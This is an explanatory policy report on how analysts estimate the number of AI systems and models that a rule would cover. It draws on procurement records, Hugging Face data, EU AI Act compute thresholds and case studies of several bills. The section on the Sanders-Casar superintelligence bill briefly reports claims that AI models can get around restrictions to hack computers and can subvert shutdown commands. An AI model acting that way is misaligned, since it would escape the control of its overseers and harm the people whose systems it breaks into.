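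The contract date can also be misleading. Suppose a European employer bought its personnel software in 2019 and the supplier first released the ranking feature in January 2028. An analyst who relied on the contract date would count the feature as an existing system, even though it came onto the market after the December 2027 cut-off for listed uses.

### Linking one record to another

No single administrative file covers every way AI comes into use, so researchers have begun to combine them. Lurie, Fauser and colleagues (2026), in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, linked the federal inventory to two sets of records that agencies produce under older laws, as Das and colleagues describe. An agency publishes a system-of-records notice when it keeps files on individuals and retrieves information from them by name or another identifier. It submits an information collection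 request to get approval for a form or survey that it wants members of the public to complete.

Privacy notices and information collection requests can supply details that contracts and inventories often lack. A privacy notice describes whose data an agency holds and who it shares them with, which helps to show whether a tool affects individuals. An information collection request describes the questions people have to answer, so it may reveal that an agency feeds their answers into an automated check. But a tool that analyses satellite images of crops may need neither document, so its absence from both would not be evidence that the agency had hidden anything.

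Like Das and colleagues, Lurie and colleagues adapted general record-linkage methods. They also matched the inventory's 2024 entries to those for 2025. Matching was difficult because there were no permanent identification numbers, the inventory appears only once a year, and the records describe systems at different levels of detail. One privacy notice might cover a database that feeds five AI tools, and a tool might draw on several databases, so a matched pair does not necessarily represent one system.

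Linking the inventory to contracts is no easier. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* finds a supplier's name in only 115 of the 445 high-impact entries for 2025. Some of those names are placeholders such as "Not available", and the field contains no contract number. Some of the blanks may be for tools that agencies built themselves. Agencies could make it much easier to link future entries by adding a contract number to each one for purchased AI.

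Successfully linking the two lists would also make it possible to estimate how many systems are missing from both. Suppose a register lists 100 systems, a contract search finds 150, and 50 are on both lists. The search found half of the registered systems. If it also found half of all systems, there are 300 in total, of which 100 are on neither list.

This method, known as capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list does not make a system more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because both lists are likely to include a well-known product with "AI" in its name and to miss a $5 pilot. The estimate of 300 would therefore probably be too low. Matching errors can make the estimate too high. If the analyst recognised only 25 of the 50 shared systems, the same calculation would give 600.

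### Records of private companies

Agencies create most of these records to control spending or comply with privacy law, so a contract stays on file even if an official reads an AI definition narrowly. The records also include dates, prices and suppliers' names, which many registers lack. However, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* points out that procurement records are more informative about which models a government has licensed than about which offices routinely use them.

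Private companies generally do not have to publish their contracts. A legislature planning a rule on hiring tools can use public records to look up what its own personnel department bought, but not what supermarkets, banks or hospital chains bought. Public purchases are also not representative of private ones, because public bodies buy software for policing and benefits that few companies need, and their tender rules may lead them to different suppliers.

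Public contracts can help identify products. New York's labour department uses Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, to match job seekers with vacancies. An analyst can learn from the contract that the product exists and roughly what it does, then ask the supplier how many private employers use it and which features they have switched on. The supplier can decline to answer unless a law requires it to. No supplier's customer list will include the employers that built their own tools.

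## Audits of open-source models and counts by training compute

Private companies rarely disclose what AI they buy, but many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Its records can help estimate how many models a rule for AI developers would cover. They are much less useful for a rule on hiring or lending, because people who download a model do not have to tell Hugging Face how they use it.

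### What a model's page shows

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models then publicly available on Hugging Face. A model's page holds its files, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and has fields for the licence, task, languages, upload date and number of downloads.

The page can also list a parent model if the developer started from an existing one. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, or quantise it by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They can also attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or merge several models into one.

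Laufer and colleagues used these links to draw family trees. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains the base model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of the derivatives come directly from IBM's model, and only two of those have descendants. This family adds 147 to a count of model pages but only one to a count of original models.

The trees are incomplete because they depend on developers naming the parent model. They can also split one product into several families. Each size of the Qwen1.5 language model, for example, counts as a separate base model.

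About 67 per cent of models have a model card, the developer's written description of the model. Half of the cards have fewer than about 240 words. On average, a parent model's card is roughly twice as long as a derivative's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Even a long model card cannot show how other people use the model, such as whether a company uses a text classifier to sort job applications or customer complaints.

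### What downloads measure

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models made up 45 per cent of those on the site but 97.6 per cent of downloads.

The researchers listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Only 2,875 different models appeared on these lists. They make up about 0.15 per cent of the models on the site but 49.6 per cent of all downloads. A random sample of 1,000 models would contain only one or two of them on average, so an analyst should classify the popular models separately and draw a random sample from the rest.

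Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company might download a model once and use it to serve ten million customers, while automated tests might download the same model every day without anyone using the results. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its tests download a small model called OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses now.

To reduce this problem, the researchers base many of their results only on downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This filter makes sense for measuring which new models are popular, but not for counting existing systems, because it also excludes companies that download a five-year-old model and use it.

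Download figures can also point to the wrong developer. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads (16.4 per cent) went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek, which trains its own, had 9.6 per cent. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculate shares that credit downloads to the developer of the base model. Those shares are a better guide to who has duties under the AI Act, because the Act rarely treats someone who repackages a model as its provider.

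### Which models count as general-purpose

A hub is more useful for a rule that covers models regardless of how people use them. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models and high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

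The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, which is hard to check for 1.86 million models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide a simpler, non-binding criterion. A model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

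Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. For many language models, the European Commission gives this approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six comes from adding the operations per parameter for each token, which are about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the weights.

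One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is estimated as 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²², which is below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ and meets the criterion. An analyst who sorted the hub by parameter count would misclassify both.

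The criterion has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because it performs one narrow task. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. An automated search can apply the numerical threshold, but a person would have to check for these exceptions.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It had considered several smaller models when choosing that number, but later decided they were unrepresentative because academics and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. It raised the threshold to 10²³ without an amendment to the Act, so an estimate based on the draft guidelines would have been out of date within three months. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²² after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10²³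 after about 17 trillion.

The analyst must then identify the provider. If a company uploads its model to Hugging Face, the company is the provider, not Hugging Face. The model must also be on the EU market, which requires someone to supply it "in the course of a commercial activity", though not necessarily for money. This could exclude some hobbyists, and a model's page may not show whether its developer has a commercial purpose. The question affects many models. Longpre and colleagues attribute 38.7 per cent of all-time downloads, after filtering, to models from users with no listed organisation.

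### Why most derivatives fall outside

Under the European Commission's indicative test, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

This test is hard to meet under the formula. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves *P* unchanged, so the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute equals the ratio of the numbers of tokens. To become the provider of the 600-million-parameter model above, a developer would have to fine-tune it on more than 12 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would use one 36,000th of the original compute. Quantising a model usually involves no further training.

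In the Granite family, the duties would therefore normally fall on IBM alone, if its base model meets the criterion. None of the other 146 pages would add a provider unless its developer had carried out an exceptionally large training run. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission likewise expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the duties, and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently pass the test.

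Published counts suggest that few models on Hugging Face qualify. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ training operations in May 2025. Some of these are closed models that are not on Hugging Face, but even if all 324 were, they would be about one in 5,700 of its models. If the true number were ten times as high, they would be about one in 570.

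The one-third test becomes much stricter when the original developer keeps its compute secret. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use 10²³ operations instead for an ordinary general-purpose model. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A modifier who knows this becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, after using more than about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the modifier cannot find out, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²², which is fifty times lower.

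A company that isn't covered by the duties for models can still have duties for a system. If it fine-tunes a small model to rank job applicants and sells the product, the high-risk rules can apply even if the fine-tuning took only an hour.

### The open-source exemption

Many models on Hugging Face have open licences, and the AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties. The exemption does not apply to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

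| Duty of the provider | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
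| Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

An open-source model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations should be counted among the models that need a training summary, but not among those that need technical documentation. A single total for "covered models" would not show this difference.

To qualify as open source, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. A model that people can use only on its provider's paid website does not qualify either.

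Licence labels on the hub are a reasonable starting point. Laufer and colleagues found that two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up more than 60 per cent of the licences developers report. Models with a non-commercial Creative Commons licence clearly fail the Commission's conditions. Google's Gemma licence is harder to classify. It bans some uses, including generating pornography, and the guidelines allow only proportionate restrictions that address significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

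Licence labels are not always reliable. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that 15 per cent of derivatives had a different licence from their parent. Many changed from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Derivatives of Gemma models that changed licence, for instance, most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the original terms. The researchers suggest some of these changes may break the parent's licence.

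This would badly distort an estimate for a rule that covered every model on the hub, but it matters much less for the AI Act, because most derivatives have no duties to be exempted from. An analyst can focus on the few hundred base models and read their licences in full.

### How many models exceed 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI lists 33 models above the systemic-risk threshold. The group searched recent releases from large developers, benchmark rankings and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but it cannot confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count is a minimum for December 2026.

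Epoch AI counts training runs rather than releases. Its forecasts count DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This is close to the Commission's approach, under which, according to Orrick, further training by the original provider never creates a new model. Counts that list every named version would be too high for estimating how many models the rule covers.

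Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the number will grow. They started with the total computing power the world will devote to AI, which they expect to increase about fourfold each year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would be used to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

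| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts fell within their ranges every time. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker evidence because they built the method with data from the same years. The 2024 figure is a better test, although they took the size of that year's largest model from the data. They predicted 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24.

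Epoch AI similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2027, compared with a median of 24 from Kumar and Manning. Its range is wider, from about 10 if progress disappoints investors to about 80 if investment booms. By 2030 the range is 61 to 528. The agreement between the two medians is only limited evidence that they are right, because both teams relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

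That database includes models that are, for example, widely cited, expensive or popular. It probably contains most models that were among the largest of their time, but it misses many smaller ones. Of the 324 models that Epoch AI thought were above 10²³, only 156 met its conditions for being notable. A forecast based on this database would therefore be far too low for the general-purpose threshold, even if it were about right for the systemic-risk threshold.

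### From a compute count to legal coverage

None of these figures is a count of models with duties under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning's method includes models that are offered only outside the EU. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above 10²⁵ does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a much better source for this tier than outside estimates.

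The date test makes the largest difference for now. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list get this later deadline, provided that they were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The figure of 33 is therefore a poor estimate of how many models must already comply in December 2026, because it consists almost entirely of models with the later deadline and omits every model released since the summer of 2025.

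Unlike the exemption for existing private high-risk systems, the one for older general-purpose models has an end date. Those still on the market come under the duties in August 2027, whether or not they have changed, so the number of covered models will jump then. Upload dates on Hugging Face can help identify these older models. The site has recorded them accurately since March 2022, although a developer may have released a model elsewhere first.

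### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. If this continues, a threshold that only the largest model meets today will be about one-twentieth of the largest model's compute in two years and about one-hundredth in three. By then, many developers will be able to afford a training run of that size. Older models also stay in the count, so the total keeps rising even in a year with few releases.

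In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models passing 10²⁵ each year also grows, from 32 in 2026 to 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. If that forecast holds, a regulator that planned its staff for the 45 models at the end of 2025 would have more than three times as many to supervise three years later.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 releases a year from 2025 to 2028, making the regulator's workload easier to predict. But it could cover a model in 2025 and leave out an equally powerful one in 2028. This is sensible if the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences, but not if it comes from what the model can do. The AI Act uses a fixed number, which the Commission must adjust when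 technology makes this necessary.

### What undisclosed training data does to the estimate

The formula requires both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Longpre and colleagues obtained or estimated the parameter count for 98 per cent of models on Hugging Face, partly from file sizes. The number of training tokens cannot be worked out from file size, and the standard fields on a model's page do not include it.

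The number of training tokens can determine whether the rule covers a model. A language model with three billion parameters is below the general-purpose threshold if its developer trained it on 3 trillion tokens (5.4 × 10²² FLOP), and well above it if the developer used 15 trillion (2.7 × 10²³ FLOP). An analyst who knows only the model's size has to report both possibilities.

Developers have become less open about their training data. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent by 2025. Some developers withhold the data but publish the number of tokens, so analysts can probably calculate compute for a larger share of models than these figures suggest.

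For many closed models, outsiders know neither the size nor the number of training tokens, so Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. Models with more compute generally score better. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and so would have placed that model in the wrong legal tier.

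Epoch AI labels nine of its 33 model estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. The speculative group includes OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both very probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because their developers have ample computing power and earlier models from the same companies were already above it. The uncertainty matters most for models close to the threshold, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 1.6 × 10²⁵. If that estimate were off by a factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as low as 7.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, or as high as 3.5 × 10²⁵.

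Providers can make much better estimates because they have their own records. The European Commission asks them for estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. Some doubt remains near the threshold even with that margin, since a provider that reports 9 × 10²² operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10²³.

### Scans of code repositories

Compute counts and hub audits describe models, not the software that people build with them. Some of that software is visible on code-sharing sites such as GitHub. Programmers usually list the libraries a project needs in a file such as "requirements.txt" or "package.json". An analyst can search these files for libraries that train or run models, such as PyTorch and scikit-learn, or that connect to a commercial AI service.

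A scan for AI libraries can find tools that nobody calls AI. If a bank's programmer used scikit-learn to fit a logistic-regression credit score, the library's name will probably be in the project's files, whatever the bank calls the result. But if the programmer copied the weights into a separate program, the scan will miss that program because it needs no AI library. The scan will also miss software that contacts an AI service directly over the web, and most private companies' code, which is not public.

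A project that lists an AI library as a dependency may not be deployed. It may be a student's exercise, a tutorial or an abandoned prototype. Programmers also leave libraries on the list after removing the feature that needed them. The test program that keeps downloading OPT-125M has a working connection to an AI model, but it makes no decisions about anyone. Counting projects can also understate use, because a single project may be running at 500 companies.

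The analyst has to examine a sample to turn a scan into an estimate. Suppose a scan finds 10,000 projects with an AI library. The analyst investigates 200 at random and finds that 40 are in use, four of them for hiring or lending. The best estimate is that 2,000 of the 10,000 projects are in use, including 200 for hiring or lending. Because the sample contains only four hiring or lending projects, the true number of these projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500. The estimate also counts projects, not the organisations that run them.

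Scans work better inside an organisation. A bank can search its private code as well as its public projects, then compare the results with the list of programs running on its servers. This removes abandoned prototypes, and the bank can ask the owners of the remaining programs what each one is used to decide.

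## Cases where a rule reached more or fewer systems than expected

A government can search its own equipment and contracts before it adopts a rule, but San Francisco did so only afterwards. In 2019 the city banned its departments from using facial recognition, then reviewed the technology they had and found that the ban had made staff iPhones illegal. Opponents of two later bills, one on workplace software in California and one on superintelligence in the US Congress, said these would also cover too much. By contrast, few employers seem to have done anything in response to New York City's hiring-tool law, and nobody outside those companies can tell why.

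### San Francisco's ban on facial recognition

Before the vote, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, the ban's main sponsor, said it was unclear how many departments used surveillance technology and for what purposes, according to KQED. The police had reportedly stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. A representative told the city's Board of Supervisors that the police department would need two to four more employees to comply, but the board had no list of the surveillance technology that departments owned.

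San Francisco's *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it. The definition included any automated or semi-automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face, which is how Face ID unlocks an iPhone. Because the ban applied to keeping the technology as well as using it, it covered departments' iPhones even with Face ID switched off. Lee Hepner, an aide to Supervisor Aaron Peskin, confirmed this, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019), which draws on reporting by Wired.

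The ordinance exempted some phones, but only from its general rules for "surveillance technology", which require a department to get the board's approval for a written policy on each tool. Those rules excluded 15 kinds of equipment, including office telephones and mobile phones with only the manufacturer's standard features. None of the exclusions applied to the ban, which had its own definition and overrode the rest of the chapter. A lawyer who searched the text for "telephone" would have found an exemption and could easily have concluded that the ban didn't cover staff phones.

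The board gave its final approval on 4 June 2019, and the ban took effect in July, according to American Legal Publishing's version of the city code. The ban had no exception for facial recognition technology that departments already owned, though they could keep using their other surveillance tools while they wrote policies for them. Departments had 60 days from the effective date to submit an inventory, so the ban on possession began about two months before the city was due to find out which departments had facial recognition. Anyone could sue over a violation after giving the city 30 days' written notice to correct it, so in principle a resident could have sued over an unused city phone equipped with facial recognition.

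Officials recognised the problem with iPhones only during a review of surveillance technology after the ban had passed, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. They could still have missed it, because the ordinance required an inventory of "surveillance technology" but excluded standard phones from that category. A department that followed the wording exactly would have left its iPhones off the list. An inventory meant to test a prohibition has to use the prohibition's definition. Techdirt describes the number of affected devices as "untold".

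Around the same time, police staff hurried to disable a system that searched mug shots by face. Neither the public nor Peskin's office had known about it. Techdirt reports that the police asked the supplier, DataWorks Plus, to disable the software, according to one of the company's vice presidents. According to police documents, however, the department dismantled the servers and let the contract lapse after a 90-day trial, apparently in January 2019. If so, it is unclear what was left to disable later that year. By both accounts, the police had obtained the software, even though the city said it had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017.

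The review found a harmless system that the ban covered by accident and a police system of the kind that worried the ban's supporters. An analyst would have found both before the vote by checking two ordinary records. The city's list of staff phones would have shown which models had Face ID, and the police department's contracts would have included one with DataWorks Plus that was originally due to run through 2020.

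### The amendment

Peskin also sponsored the correction, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019). The board passed it 11–0 on 10 December and again, finally, on 17 December. It took effect on 20 January 2020, so the phones had been illegal for about six months. The amendment lets a department possess face recognition technology on four conditions:

1. The technology is a "stock, manufacturer-installed capability", and the city needs the product's other functions for essential work.
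2. The department did not acquire the product for its face recognition.
3. Nobody can delete the face recognition from the product.
4. The department does not use it.

Before a new purchase, the department must find in writing that it is not buying the product for face recognition, and the city's purchasing officer must find in writing that the product is unavailable without that feature. Hepner told Smart Cities Dive that this was partly a message to manufacturers that the city would buy a device without the technology if they made one.

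The fourth condition means that staff still cannot unlock a city phone with their face and have to type a passcode, as Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) points out. Other places avoided the problem when they wrote their bans. Brookline, Massachusetts, passed one with an exemption for personal devices on 11 December 2019, according to the digital rights group EFF. San Francisco finally approved its own correction six days later. Boston went further in June 2020 and let city employees use facial recognition to unlock their phones, according to Tech Brew (2020).

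| Existing system | San Francisco, July 2019 | San Francisco, from January 2020 | Boston, 2020 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| City iPhone with Face ID switched off | Illegal | Legal on four conditions | Legal |
| City iPhone that staff unlock by face | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Police software that searches mug shots by face | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

San Francisco's iPhones are no longer illegal, but any department that possesses face recognition technology must still certify every year that it complies with the conditions and publish the certificate on its website. An estimate of how many departments have paperwork to do would therefore have to include those with iPhones, even though the phones no longer count toward the devices the city must give up.

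The amendment may also have opened a gap. The original ban covered any information obtained from face recognition, whoever owned the software, while the new text covers information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". This could be read to let San Francisco's police accept a match that another police force found with its own system, or to still forbid it if an officer opens the result on a city computer. An analyst who estimated the amendment's effect by counting phones would have missed this change, because it concerns systems that the city does not own.

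### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), which covered software that helps employers make decisions about workers. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), the bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have banned some uses outright, such as inferring workers' religion or punishing them for unionising. According to National Law Review, employers would also have had to give workers and job applicants written notice that they used such systems in employment decisions.

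Newsom objected mainly to the bill's breadth. In the veto message quoted by HR Dive, he wrote that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, gives basic scheduling and workflow software as its own examples. State senator Choi had made a similar complaint in *Veto Request* (2025), writing that the bill regulated low-risk systems and also applied where a person was involved in the decision.

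State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "groundbreaking" step towards protecting workers from unjust or opaque decisions by AI, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). He argued that businesses were increasingly using AI to raise productivity. This supports regulating serious decisions but doesn't directly answer the objection about harmless tools. The bill's structure partly answers it, because the strictest rules concerned serious matters such as dismissal, discipline and discrimination, while the broad duty only required a notice. McNerney's supporters could add that workers cannot challenge a decision if they do not know that software contributed to it.

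The two men were largely describing different duties, which cover different numbers of employers. Suppose, as an invented example, that among 1,000 employers, 700 use software to set shifts, 200 use it to score applicants, and ten let it dismiss people without human review. A notice duty that applied to any of the three uses would cover between 700 and 910 employers, depending on how much the groups overlap, while the ban on dismissal by software alone would cover ten. Either side could use a single figure for "employers covered by SB 7" to support its case.

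A survey of employers could have supplied real numbers if it had covered what each tool does and whether a person reviews the output. Knowing the type of software is not enough. Scheduling software, for example, includes programs that fill a rota in alphabetical order, which pose little risk. It also includes programs that give the best shifts to the fastest workers, which affect people's income and which the EU AI Act may treat as high-risk. A survey could have shown how common each kind was in California, but legislators would still have had to decide whether workers should be told about it.

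According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), Newsom also thought that forthcoming regulations from the state's privacy agency already partly covered some of these uses, but he did not say how far. If he was right, the useful figure was the number of tools covered by SB 7 but not by the privacy rules, which would have been smaller than the bill's total coverage. To estimate it, an analyst would have needed to apply both texts to the same list of tools.

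### The superintelligence bill and today's models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

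Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti's paraphrase mentions only systems that exceed human ability. The summary does not specify which humans set the standard. Today's leading models arguably match an average office worker across a broad range of written tasks. Far fewer systems would qualify if the standard were the best specialist in each field.

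Critics have focused on another category, systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development".

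Reason argues that models already in use have this trait, and quotes the sponsors as evidence. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which matches another trait on the list. If both statements are true, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

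The wording mostly supports this reading, but is ambiguous. "Automate the process" could mean carrying out all of AI research without people, or any part of it. If a part is enough, a model that writes and runs the code for an experiment qualifies, and so do many ordinary coding assistants. If it means the whole process, a model that still needs researchers to direct it would not meet this half of the test. A press release does not settle the matter, because a court would apply the statute's words to evidence about a particular model.

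Such a model could still "greatly accelerate" research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by between 50 and 100 per cent. Reason acknowledges that people could disagree about whether even a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Without a number in the rule's text, a developer could measure the effect accurately and still not know whether its model was legal.

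The critics are therefore probably right that the bill would cover some models in use. Whether that is over-inclusion depends on what the sponsors want. Sanders told Cappelletti that "it doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'", and a statement from his office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would outlaw. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of such abilities. This suggests that the sponsors meant to cover dangerous models short of superintelligence, including current ones if they have these abilities.

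The announcement of the Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act describes the bill as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". A voter who supported that goal might be surprised to find that the assistant on their office computer was illegal. Even some people who want regulation think the bill is too broad. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes the bill's permanent ban. In November, Casar himself said a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) was an important priority for the next Congress. Reason notes that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

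The estimate also depends heavily on whether a committee counts models or people. Perhaps only a few dozen models show one of the six traits, but the ban on possession applies to anyone who has a copy. If one of those models is free to download, the ban also covers everyone who has kept it on a computer. Counting people could therefore raise the estimate from the tens to the millions.

To settle the dispute, the sponsors would need test results for each leading model on each of the six traits, with a pass mark for every test, because a list of existing models' names and sizes would not show which ones have the traits. To set the pass marks, they would have to decide how much acceleration is "great". They would also need the companies' cooperation, because the bill covers models that a company deploys only internally, and outsiders have no list of those.

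### New York City's missing audits

New York City's hiring-tool law requires employers to publish their audit results, so in theory its coverage should be easy to see from outside. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites for the audits and the notices to candidates and found few of either. A reader might have expected many more, given the law's broad technology test.

An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law. Or it may use no scoring software, give its software's score too little weight for the law to apply, or have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its spreadsheet is exempt. Someone browsing employers' websites can't distinguish these cases, because the difference is in how recruiters use the score, which the law doesn't require employers to publish.

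The difficulty has a simple form. If only employers that the law covers publish audits, then

*p* = *c* × *k*

where *p* is the share of employers that publish an audit, *c* is the share that the law covers, and *k* is the share of covered employers that comply. Outsiders can observe only *p*. Suppose they check 500 employers and find audits at 25, or 5 per cent (invented figures).

| Share of employers the law covers | Share of those that comply | Employers with a published audit | Employers breaking the law |
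|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 25 of 500 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 25 of 500 | 25 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 of 500 | 225 |

Checking more employers would make the 5 per cent figure more precise but would not show which row is right. In the first row, the law is working as written but covers very few employers, so a city council would respond by widening the definition. If the last row is right, the law covers half of all employers and most of them ignore it, and the council would hire inspectors instead.

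The assumption behind the formula is itself doubtful. A cautious employer may publish an audit it does not need, perhaps because the software company supplied one, so the number of published audits is not a reliable minimum for the number of employers the law covers. Outsiders can also miss material that exists, such as a notice an employer sends directly to candidates.

In 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law. The auditors rechecked companies that the city's consumer and worker protection department had already reviewed and found far more possible violations than the department had, which suggests that the department missed some. But a possible violation is a real one only if the company uses a covered tool, so the auditors' count doesn't measure the law's coverage either.

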